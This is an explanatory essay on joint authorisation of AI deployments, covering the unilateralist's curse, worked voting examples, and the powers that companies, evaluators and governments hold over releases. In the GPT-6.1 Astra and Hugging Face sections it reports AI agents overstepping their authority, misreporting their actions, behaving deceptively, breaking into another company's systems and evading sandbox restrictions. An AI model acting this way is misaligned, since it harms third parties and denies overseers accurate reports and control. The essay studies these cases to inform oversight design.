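# Multi-party authorisation of AI deployments when overseers hold different information

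## Why several overseers are asked to approve one deployment

Joint authorisation is a rule that an AI system may be deployed only if more than one person or body consents. For instance, a company's board, an outside testing organisation and a government institute might all have to agree. Each usually knows something about the system that the others do not. How well the rule works depends a great deal on whether they share that knowledge before deciding.

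Deployment means putting a particular AI system to work, whether by releasing it publicly, giving selected customers access or using it inside the developer's business. The applicant is the party seeking approval, usually the developer. An overseer is a person or body whose consent counts in deciding whether the deployment may go ahead. A k-of-n rule requires at least k approvals from n overseers, such as two out of three. When k equals n, the rule is unanimity, and every overseer has a veto, meaning they can block the deployment whatever the others decide.

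Overseers usually answer only yes or no. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on finding an option that everyone will accept, models stakeholders who accept or reject a proposal without stating how much they value each possible outcome. Acceptance means that the proposal is, by that stakeholder's own criterion, at least as good as whatever would otherwise be used. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a range of approval, from a yes/no vote before development begins to richer decisions that depend on how the finished system behaves. It also calls for a separate authorisation for each use case, because organisations often repurpose AI systems. Approval to sort a hospital's appointments, for example, is little evidence that the same model should be used in a weapons laboratory.

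Joint authorisation can produce two kinds of error. A wrong approval lets a dangerous system into use, and a wrong refusal blocks a system that the pooled evidence, meaning everything the overseers know between them, would have cleared. The definitions deliberately judge approvals by what the system is really like and refusals by what the overseers could have known. Refusing a system that looked dangerous on the pooled evidence is therefore not a mistake, even if the system would have turned out harmless.

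### Two reasons for a second signature

Institutions ask for a second signature for two different reasons. One is to stop a rogue or careless insider. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon, whether through a mistake or a forbidden act. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with such a weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception, and both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. Because the second person is there to check the same act, they have to know what the first person knows.

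Computer security borrowed the idea, which the US standards agency NIST calls "dual authorization". NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* warns that the two signers may collude, so organisations should consider rotating the duty, and that waiting for a second signature can be dangerous when safety calls for an immediate response. AI developers also use dual authorization. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* includes two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy of the company's models. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a broader pattern in which no employee has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason.

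The other reason for a second signature is to add a second judgement, which is wasted if both signers have the same information. They can still catch a thief, but they will tend to make the same mistake about a model. Two officers can verify a launch order by checking it against the same code, but no such check settles whether an AI system is dangerous, and honest overseers will disagree about it. A refusal may come from the only overseer who found a real flaw, or from one whose test gave a false alarm. Joint authorisation of AI deployments is mainly about judgement, and the arguments for it, along with most of its problems, come from overseers holding different information.

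### The most optimistic estimate decides

When several actors can each release the same technology, releases will happen too often, even if every actor wants only what is good for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. Each actor has to estimate whether a release would do more good than harm, and these estimates contain errors. Because any one actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the more actors there are, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the truth. In one of the paper's illustrations, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, lowering the temperature for everybody.

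The model behind this is short. Let V be the true value of the release, positive if it does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases if the result is above zero. When V is negative, let p be the chance that a single actor mistakes it for positive. The chance that at least one of them does so is then

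1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of a harmful release is then 40% with three actors and about 50% with four, and it approaches 100% as more actors join.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving every actor a veto instead creates the same problem in reverse. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and good initiatives fail too often. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, perhaps sometimes because it is honestly mistaken about the common good. The table below applies the model to three actors, with a harmful release (V = −1) in one column and an equally beneficial one (V = +1) in the other.

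| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three may release | 40% | 0.4% |
| Two of the three must agree | 7% | 7% |
| All three must agree | 0.4% | 40% |
| The three average their estimates and act on the result | 4% | 4% |

Giving every overseer a veto shifts the bias towards caution rather than removing it. If harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, unanimity is still better than a majority vote when a harmful release is a little more than five times as bad as the loss of a beneficial one. Many people would put the ratio far higher for a dangerous AI system.

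Averaging does better than a majority vote in both columns because it uses how strongly each actor leans, which a yes/no vote discards. It also requires the actors to tell each other what they know. Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about sharing as a remedy because it takes time, the information may itself be hazardous, and people can still disagree after a full briefing.

The unilateralist's curse affects actors who take their own estimate at face value. An actor who anticipates the problem can require a higher estimated value before acting, and in one version of the model the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two actors to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a common mistake to think that the curse applies to agents however they reason. That seems right in theory, but Bostrom and colleagues had already doubted that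 people can make the correction in practice, since the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number and humans only approximate the model's ideal reasoner.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" raises a historical objection to its own case for deferring to peers, which is that a good deal of progress came from mavericks who ignored theirs. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would presumably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. The paper replies that the successes of such people may be easier to remember than the failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past only because other forces, such as excessive deference to authority, held people back too much. It is not obvious that a developer with revenue waiting on a release is held back in this way.

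The argument applies to only some AI deployments, though. If one developer holds a system, only that developer can release it, and there is no group of potential releasers to produce the curse. The argument does apply where several developers have comparable systems and the most optimistic of them moves first, or where an applicant needs just one approval and may choose which overseer to ask. Requiring three signatures on one developer's release does nothing about the other developers. For that one release, the extra signatures help because they replace a single estimate with several, and independent errors tend to cancel out.

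### Risks that one institution would accept

An institution may take a risk by mistake, or it may take one knowingly because it would get the gain while most of the loss would fall on other people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, argues for shared oversight on both grounds. A committee drawn from different institutions can pool what its members know, which makes it less likely to take a risk by accident. It also gives more weight to aims that all its members share, such as public safety, than to aims that matter to only one of them, which makes it less likely to take a risk knowingly.

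Critch and Krueger illustrate deliberate risk-taking with two groups, each willing to expose the public to some danger for the sake of its own goals, such as a political agenda. A catastrophe would hurt both groups, so if both take part in governing the system, both will argue for public safety, while only one will argue for each private agenda. Critch and Krueger call the objective "reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking", and they want the group to remain able to take risks that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The argument depends on the overseers wanting different things, because two companies that would both profit from an early release would also both argue for haste.

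A related objective is to reduce races between developers. When several parties cannot share control of one system, each has a reason to build its own first so that it has some say in how the technology is used. Easy and appealing ways of sharing control would weaken that pressure. Antitrust law is an obstacle because cooperation between competitors can become collusion, and Critch and Krueger accept that control-sharing would need safeguards to prevent this.

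Their broader aim is to make collaborative governance easier, where collaboration means exchanging reliable information and commitments. They also list its drawbacks. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and interactions between their operations can cause unexpected errors. Collaborating institutions can gain too much power over outsiders. Their members can fall into groupthink, adjusting their beliefs to fit the consensus, although contact with another institution can also disrupt groupthink within their own. Larger bodies are harder to coordinate. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because each of three people signing a form can assume that another did the checking. Groupthink is probably the most damaging of these for joint authorisation, because overseers who have talked themselves into agreement no longer provide the separate judgements that justified having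 several of them.

Critch and Krueger leave open when shared oversight does better than independent oversight, a question they call daunting. They suggest looking for lessons in the record of other hazardous work, including both accidents in aviation and shipping and the long safe operation of certain nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. Their case for shared oversight therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement. They also propose systems that any member of a diverse committee could order to shut down. This veto creates a bias towards stopping, because the more members there are, the more likely it is that one of them stops a system that should have kept running.

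### Three overseers and three tests

A small example makes the role of private evidence easier to follow. A developer applies to deploy a new AI system. The overseers are a committee of the developer's board, an outside evaluator and a government institute. Before any testing, the chance that the system is dangerous is 50%. Each overseer runs a different test and keeps the result private. Each test is right 80% of the time: a safe system passes with a probability of 80%, and a dangerous system fails with a probability of 80%. The errors are independent, so a mistake in one test makes a mistake in another no more likely. (This is generous. Overseers who rely on the same data or methods will often miss the same flaw.)

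How worried should an overseer be after seeing a pass? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass).

Suppose half of all systems are dangerous, and that dangerous systems pass review 20% of the time and safe ones 80% of the time. The probability that a system is dangerous and passes is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability that a system passes at all is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability that a system is dangerous after one pass is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%.

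Counting gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 such applications, 500 for dangerous systems and 500 for safe ones. The board committee's test passes 100 dangerous and 400 safe systems, so the risk that a system that passed is dangerous is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Of those, the evaluator's test passes 20 dangerous and 320 safe systems, which lowers the risk to 20 out of 340, or 5.9%. The institute's test then passes 4 dangerous and 256 safe systems, which lowers it to 4 out of 260, or 1.5%. The systems that fail the institute's test are 16 dangerous and 64 safe ones, so their risk is back at 20%.

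The odds that the deployment is dangerous start at 1 to 1. Each pass divides them by four and each fail multiplies them by four, so one fail cancels one pass, whatever order the results arrive in.

Overseers also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. A strict overseer approves if the probability of danger is 10% or less, and a moderate one if it is 25% or less. The table shows the pooled evidence for each combination of results and the decision each kind of overseer would make after seeing all of it.

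| Results of the three tests | Applications out of 1,000 | Probability of danger | Strict overseer | Moderate overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 260 | 1.5% | approves | approves |
| Two passes, one fail | 240 | 20% | refuses | approves |
| One pass, two fails | 240 | 80% | refuses | refuses |
| Three fails | 260 | 98.5% | refuses | refuses |

Suppose first that all three overseers are moderate and that each looks only at its own test. Each approves after a pass, which means a 20% risk, and refuses after a fail, which means an 80% risk. If one approval is enough, the overseers let through 244 of the 500 dangerous systems and block 4 safe ones. Under unanimity, they let through 4 dangerous systems and block 244 safe ones. A two-out-of-three rule produces 52 errors of each kind, and its decisions always match those that moderate overseers would make if they saw all three results.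 Unanimity, by contrast, refuses all 240 applications with two passes and one fail. By the moderate standard, all of these refusals are wrong, including the 48 of dangerous systems, because nobody could have told those systems from the rest.

Three strict overseers would approve the 260 applications that passed every test if they could see all the results. But if each knows only its own result, they refuse all 1,000 applications, because a single pass leaves the risk at 20%, which is over their limit. To approve anything, a strict overseer has to learn, or correctly infer, that another overseer's test was also a pass, which lowers the risk to 5.9%.

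## Approval, veto, delay and advice: the powers overseers hold today

In the example, the board committee, the evaluator and the government institute each had a vote. Real overseers seldom have one. Many bodies can comment on a release and a few can stop one, but a developer rarely needs anyone else's agreement before going ahead. Overseers can hold four different powers:

- The power to approve means that the deployment cannot go ahead until the overseer consents. If the overseer does nothing, the system stays unreleased.
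- The power to reverse means that someone else decides, and the decision stands unless the overseer overturns it. If the overseer does nothing, the deployment goes ahead.
- The power to delay means that the overseer can hold a deployment back for a set time, or until the developer has dealt with a stated concern. After that the original decider is free to proceed.
- The power to advise means that the overseer gives an opinion, which the decider may ignore.

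Only overseers with the power to approve count towards the n in a k-of-n rule. The power to reverse a decision amounts to a veto if the overseer learns of the decision and reverses it before the release. The power to delay a release indefinitely also amounts to a veto if the overseer alone judges whether the developer has dealt with the overseer's concern.

A committee that must approve each release can stop far more dangerous systems than one that can only reverse releases. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, suppose the developer's management releases every system that passes its own test. It releases 500, of which 100 are dangerous. A board committee with its own, equally accurate test would catch 80 of those 100 if it tested them all. If the committee has to approve each release, only 20 dangerous systems get out. If it can only reverse releases, and has time to run the same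 test on one in four, it catches 20 and the other 80 stay in use.

Advice can work as well as a vote, but only when the decider shares the advisers' standards and receives their results. A single moderate decider that sees all three test results does as well as the two-out-of-three rule. A decider that accepts any risk up to 85% also reads every report, but it releases everything except the 260 systems that failed all three tests, and 244 of the systems it releases are dangerous. A moderate overseer with the same evidence and a veto would have cut that number to 52. When the decider's standards are looser than its advisers', somebody else therefore needs the power to block a release.

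### Who decides in late 2026

The table applies these definitions to the main arrangements as of November 2026. The rows on internal sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, are based on the companies' 2025 texts.

| Overseer | Power over a release | Who decides | Evidence the overseer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Advise | OpenAI's leadership | Internal reports on what a model can do |
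| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Delay or reverse | OpenAI's leadership | Reports from leadership, and at least one outside assessor's unredacted findings |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve, together | The two officers | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies | Approve | The governance body | The safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
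| METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at Anthropic | Advise, and publish | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see, with exceptions |
| Four outside assessors at OpenAI | Advise, and publish within limits | OpenAI | What OpenAI agrees to show them |
| Outside auditor under the White House Accord | Advise | The company | Not specified |
| Board committee under the White House Accord | Oversee and have problems fixed | The company | Reports from internal teams and auditors |
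| European Commission | Reverse | The company | Documents and model access, on demand |
| UK and US government institutes | Advise | The company | What the developer provides |

Only one of the ten rows, Anthropic's pair of officers, describes joint authorisation in the strict sense, and both officers work for the applicant. Google DeepMind's framework requires consent from a single internal body. Two overseers, OpenAI's board committee and the European Commission, can stop a release that someone else has decided on. In the other rows, one party decides, with either advisers or a committee whose power to block a release is unspecified. No developer in the table needs a separate institution's consent before it can deploy. The nearest precedent for such a requirement is the joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review releases.

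### OpenAI's committee can stop a release but need not approve it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Leadership can therefore overrule the advisory group, though the group may well be influential. OpenAI (2024) wrote in an earlier safety update that company leadership "makes the final decisions".

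The board committee has more power. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if management had judged it safe, and the current framework still allows the board to reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) also lets the committee delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, apparently with no time limit, which comes close to a veto.

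This power has some legal backing. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The terms confirmed that the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, counts 20 concessions in those agreements. It considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety decisions. This requirement bears on Critch and Krueger's point that shared oversight works only if the overseers want different things, because it gives directors, at least formally, a different goal from investors.

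But the release will still happen if the committee says nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording comes from a blog post and may only loosely describe a routine, but a rule that gave either body the power to approve would need "must" instead of "may".

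OpenAI has also been changing what evidence a decision requires. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) This would give every overseer more to read, but it would not give any of them a vote. The division of powers may change as well, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

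### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

The clearest recent case of a developer stopping its own release on safety grounds came in late September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued projects without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

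The problem arose partly because OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to overstep its instructions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting back to users.

Neither account names the body that made the decision. Rai attributes it to OpenAI, and Jain explained the reasons without claiming to have decided alone. Judging from the Preparedness Framework, leadership probably decided after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The published facts don't rule out that the committee stepped in, or that management withdrew the model because it expected the committee to do so. The difference matters for the design of joint authorisation, because the case shows that a single well-advised decider can refuse if management acted on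 its own staff's evidence, but shows a veto working if the committee forced the withdrawal.

All the reported evidence came from inside the company, so outsiders also have little basis for judging whether the refusal was correct. It probably was, given what the tests found, but one cautious decision by the developer is not much of a safeguard for the next release. OpenAI released its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, although it rated the model's cyber capabilities "critical". Mint also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The institute had no power to block the release on the basis of that finding.

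Even an overseer inside the company needs time to act. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra), which was supposed to work offline, got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A board committee that meets every few weeks could not have acted that quickly, so a power to reverse decisions depends on someone closer to the system who can pause it first.

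### Sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, gave the final decision on a deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They did not need the consent of either body, so the board and the trust were advisers at that point, although a board can always replace a chief executive. Version 3.0 replaced this text in February 2026.

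Two signatures from the same management team give limited protection, because both officers read the same internal reports and work for a company that gains from the release. The second officer can still add a different attitude to risk, which helps if that officer is free to disagree.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered models that reach a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Such a model could go on general release only after the appropriate corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. This gave that body the power to approve, because the model could not be released without its decision. But the people who build the system write the safety case, and the framework does not require anyone outside Google to agree with it.

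### Outside evaluators get more access but no vote

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

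Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly.

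Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the top. At the lowest level, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. It is a little odd that at the lowest level the developer, rather than its overseer, holds the only approval power.

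OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert human control, and METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work well. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role looks more like technical help than oversight.

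Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

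The most useful of these terms for oversight is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This connects an outside body that has evidence to an inside body that can halt a release. In the worked example, the equivalent would be an evaluator that has no vote but can give its test result to a board committee with a veto. If the committee reads the result and takes it seriously, the evaluator's lack of a vote matters much less. But the pilot is not tied to any particular release, so a model could ship before the findings arrive.

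Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publicly explain the limits it worked under, but it can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (condition quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

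Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

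Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It also points out that outsiders had only six days on site after the Hugging Face breach. The outsiders, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

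A more basic criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That seems right, and the gap limits what the assessors can do as overseers of deployment. An evaluator might establish that a test is badly designed without knowing whether anyone consulted it before a release. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions.

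Giving METR or Apollo the same access as employees would provide them with more evidence but leave them as advisers, because employees usually cannot block a release either. Evaluators rely on publicity instead. A developer that ignores a damning public report may lose customers or attract regulators' attention, so it has a reason to listen to evaluators even when they have no veto. That pressure weakens if the developer controls what the report can contain, or if the report appears months after the release.

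### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

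This arrangement involves a board committee and an outside auditor with separate views of the same system, but it is not joint authorisation because neither has to consent to anything. The auditor's job, in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company could pass that assessment and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor does not have to say whether the model is fit for release.

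The board committee has a slightly stronger role, since it must make sure that the company fixes any problems found. The accord leaves each company to decide whether the committee can delay a release while problems are being fixed, though arguably the committee needs that power to carry out its duty. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has it from other sources, whereas a new committee elsewhere might have only the right to receive reports.

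Each company also finds its own auditor. The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" She heads a firm that sells AI assurance services, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A developer that can choose among auditors might prefer a lenient one, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

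The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited it when announcing their outside evaluators, so it has had some effect.

### What governments can do

The US government has asked for early access to advanced models but has not taken the power to block their release. An executive order of June 2026 asks for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. A month is enough time to test a model and warn its developer about the results, but under the order a developer that disagrees with the warning still decides whether to release the model.

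Outsiders also have difficulty judging how the US reviews work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August the government was keeping its framework for frontier models private. Evaluators and board committees that cannot read the framework cannot know what the government has checked, and may wrongly assume that it covered something they left out.

The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar legal position. It tests models before release by agreement with developers, and has no statutory power to block them. The government institute in the worked example is more powerful than the real ones because it has a vote, rather than just test results that developers will consider.

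State governments are adding other kinds of pressure. Illinois SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers. An audit provides evidence, but it becomes a power over deployment only where a law makes release conditional on the result or a regulator can act on a bad one. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court order could restrict a company's conduct, but probably long after the deployment in question.

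The European Commission has the strongest formal power of any outside body in the table. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access that may extend to source code. If necessary, it can ask the developer under Article 93 to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

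Along with these powers, the Commission can demand evidence that OpenAI's assessors have to negotiate for. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission that such a model exists, but they can then release it without waiting for a reply. The Commission can reverse a release later, which works reasonably well if customers reach the model through the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, a withdrawal cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

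## What an approval reveals when each overseer has private evidence

Few of the overseers described above have to consent before a release. But suppose the release in the worked example required unanimous approval from the board committee, the evaluator and the government institute. They vote once, at the same time, without knowing one another's test results.

If each moderate overseer follows its own test, as before, unanimity approves 4 dangerous systems (0.8% of them) and blocks 244 safe ones (48.8%), while a two-out-of-three rule approves 52 dangerous systems and blocks 52 safe ones (10.4% of each). Some of the 244 fail two or three tests, so they look dangerous even on the pooled evidence, and refusing them is not a wrong refusal as defined earlier. These figures assume that no overseer considers what the others' approval would imply about the system. An overseer that does may vote differently.

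### A vote that matters only if the others approve

An overseer is pivotal when its decision changes the outcome, given what the others decide. If release requires unanimous approval, an overseer is pivotal only when all the others approve, because a refusal by any other overseer already blocks release.

If the system fails the institute's test, that result alone puts the risk that the system is dangerous at 80%, far above a moderate overseer's limit of 25%. But the institute's vote affects the outcome only if the board committee and the evaluator both approve. If those two follow their own tests, the system must have passed both. With two passes and one fail, the risk is 20%, which is below the limit, so the institute should approve even though the system failed its test.

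This is rational, because the institute would make the same decision if it could see all three results. But the other two overseers can reason the same way. If one overseer approves regardless of its test while the other two follow theirs, the panel approves 20 dangerous systems and blocks 180 safe ones. If two approve regardless, it approves 100 dangerous systems and blocks 100 safe ones. If all three do, it approves everything, including all 500 dangerous systems, and each overseer believes the others have done the checking.

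That outcome would not last if the overseers understood it. Once the institute realises that the others approve whatever they find, it learns nothing from their approval. The risk after a failed test is then 80% again, so the institute should refuse.

Strict overseers, whose limit is 10%, refused every application when each looked only at its own result. Pivotal reasoning lets them approve some. Under unanimity, a strict overseer with a pass can reason that its approval will take effect only if the other two tests were also passes. The risk is then 1.5%, so it can safely approve. After a fail it should still refuse, because the risk would be 20% even if the other two tests were passes. The three strict overseers then approve exactly the 260 applications they would have approved if each had seen all the evidence.

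### How often an overseer approves after a failed test

Moderate overseers need to approve sometimes and reject sometimes after a failed test. Let q be the probability that an overseer approves after a fail, and assume that all three use the same q. An overseer then approves a safe system with probability 0.8 + 0.2q and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 + 0.8q.

After a failed test, the odds that the system is dangerous are 4 to 1. Approval from both of the others multiplies those odds by the square of (0.2 + 0.8q) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2q). An overseer is indifferent between approving and refusing when the resulting risk is exactly 25%, or odds of 1 to 3:

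4 × [(0.2 + 0.8q) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2q)]² = 1/3.

The solution is q ≈ 0.042, so an overseer approves after about 4% of failed tests. This is an equilibrium, meaning no overseer can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the others approved after a smaller share of failed tests, their approval would be more reassuring, and an overseer whose test failed would always want to approve. If they approved after a larger share, it would always want to refuse.

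Each overseer now approves a dangerous system 23.3% of the time instead of 20%, and all three approve it 1.3% of the time instead of 0.8%. They also approve safe systems slightly more often, so the share of safe systems blocked falls from 48.8% to 47.2%. This amounts to about 6 dangerous systems approved and 236 safe ones blocked.

By the overseers' own standards, this is a small improvement. A 25% limit implies that approving a dangerous system is three times as bad as blocking a safe one. With that weighting, the weighted total of errors is 3 × 4 + 244 = 256 if the overseers follow every test, and about 255 in equilibrium. However, anyone who takes unanimous approval to mean that a system passed all three tests will underestimate how many dangerous systems get through.

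The example has another equilibrium, in which one overseer always approves and the other two follow their tests. Neither of those two wants to approve after a fail, because the other's approval indicates only one pass, which together with the fail leaves the risk at 50%. The overseer that always approves has no reason to change, because its vote matters only when both of the others have passed the system. The total loss is 240 units, less than in the equilibrium where all three behave alike, but the panel approves 20 dangerous systems. To an outsider, all three overseers would appear to be checking the systems, though only two are.

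### Which error is worse?

Under a two-out-of-three rule, moderate overseers have a loss of 3 × 52 + 52 = 208 units, well below their loss in any of the unanimous outcomes. The rule also gives them no reason to vote against their own evidence. An overseer is pivotal when one of the others approves and the other refuses. Those votes reflect one passed test and one failed test, which cancel out, so the overseer does best to vote according to its own test result.

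Unanimity with every overseer following its test approves 48 fewer dangerous systems than a two-out-of-three rule but blocks 192 more safe ones. It is better only if approving a dangerous system is more than four times as bad as blocking a safe one, which corresponds to a risk limit below 20%. Strict overseers, whose limit implies a ratio of nine to one, should therefore prefer unanimity, while moderate overseers should prefer two out of three.

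A rule that is too lenient for its overseers distorts their votes as well. Suppose a system passes a strict overseer's test under a two-out-of-three rule. The overseer's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, and the risk is then about 20%, which is too high for it to approve. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, strict overseers approve only about 64% of the systems that pass their own tests. The panel approves 4.4% of dangerous systems and blocks 48.6% of safe ones. Unanimity would block almost the same share of safe systems but approve only 0.8% of dangerous ones.

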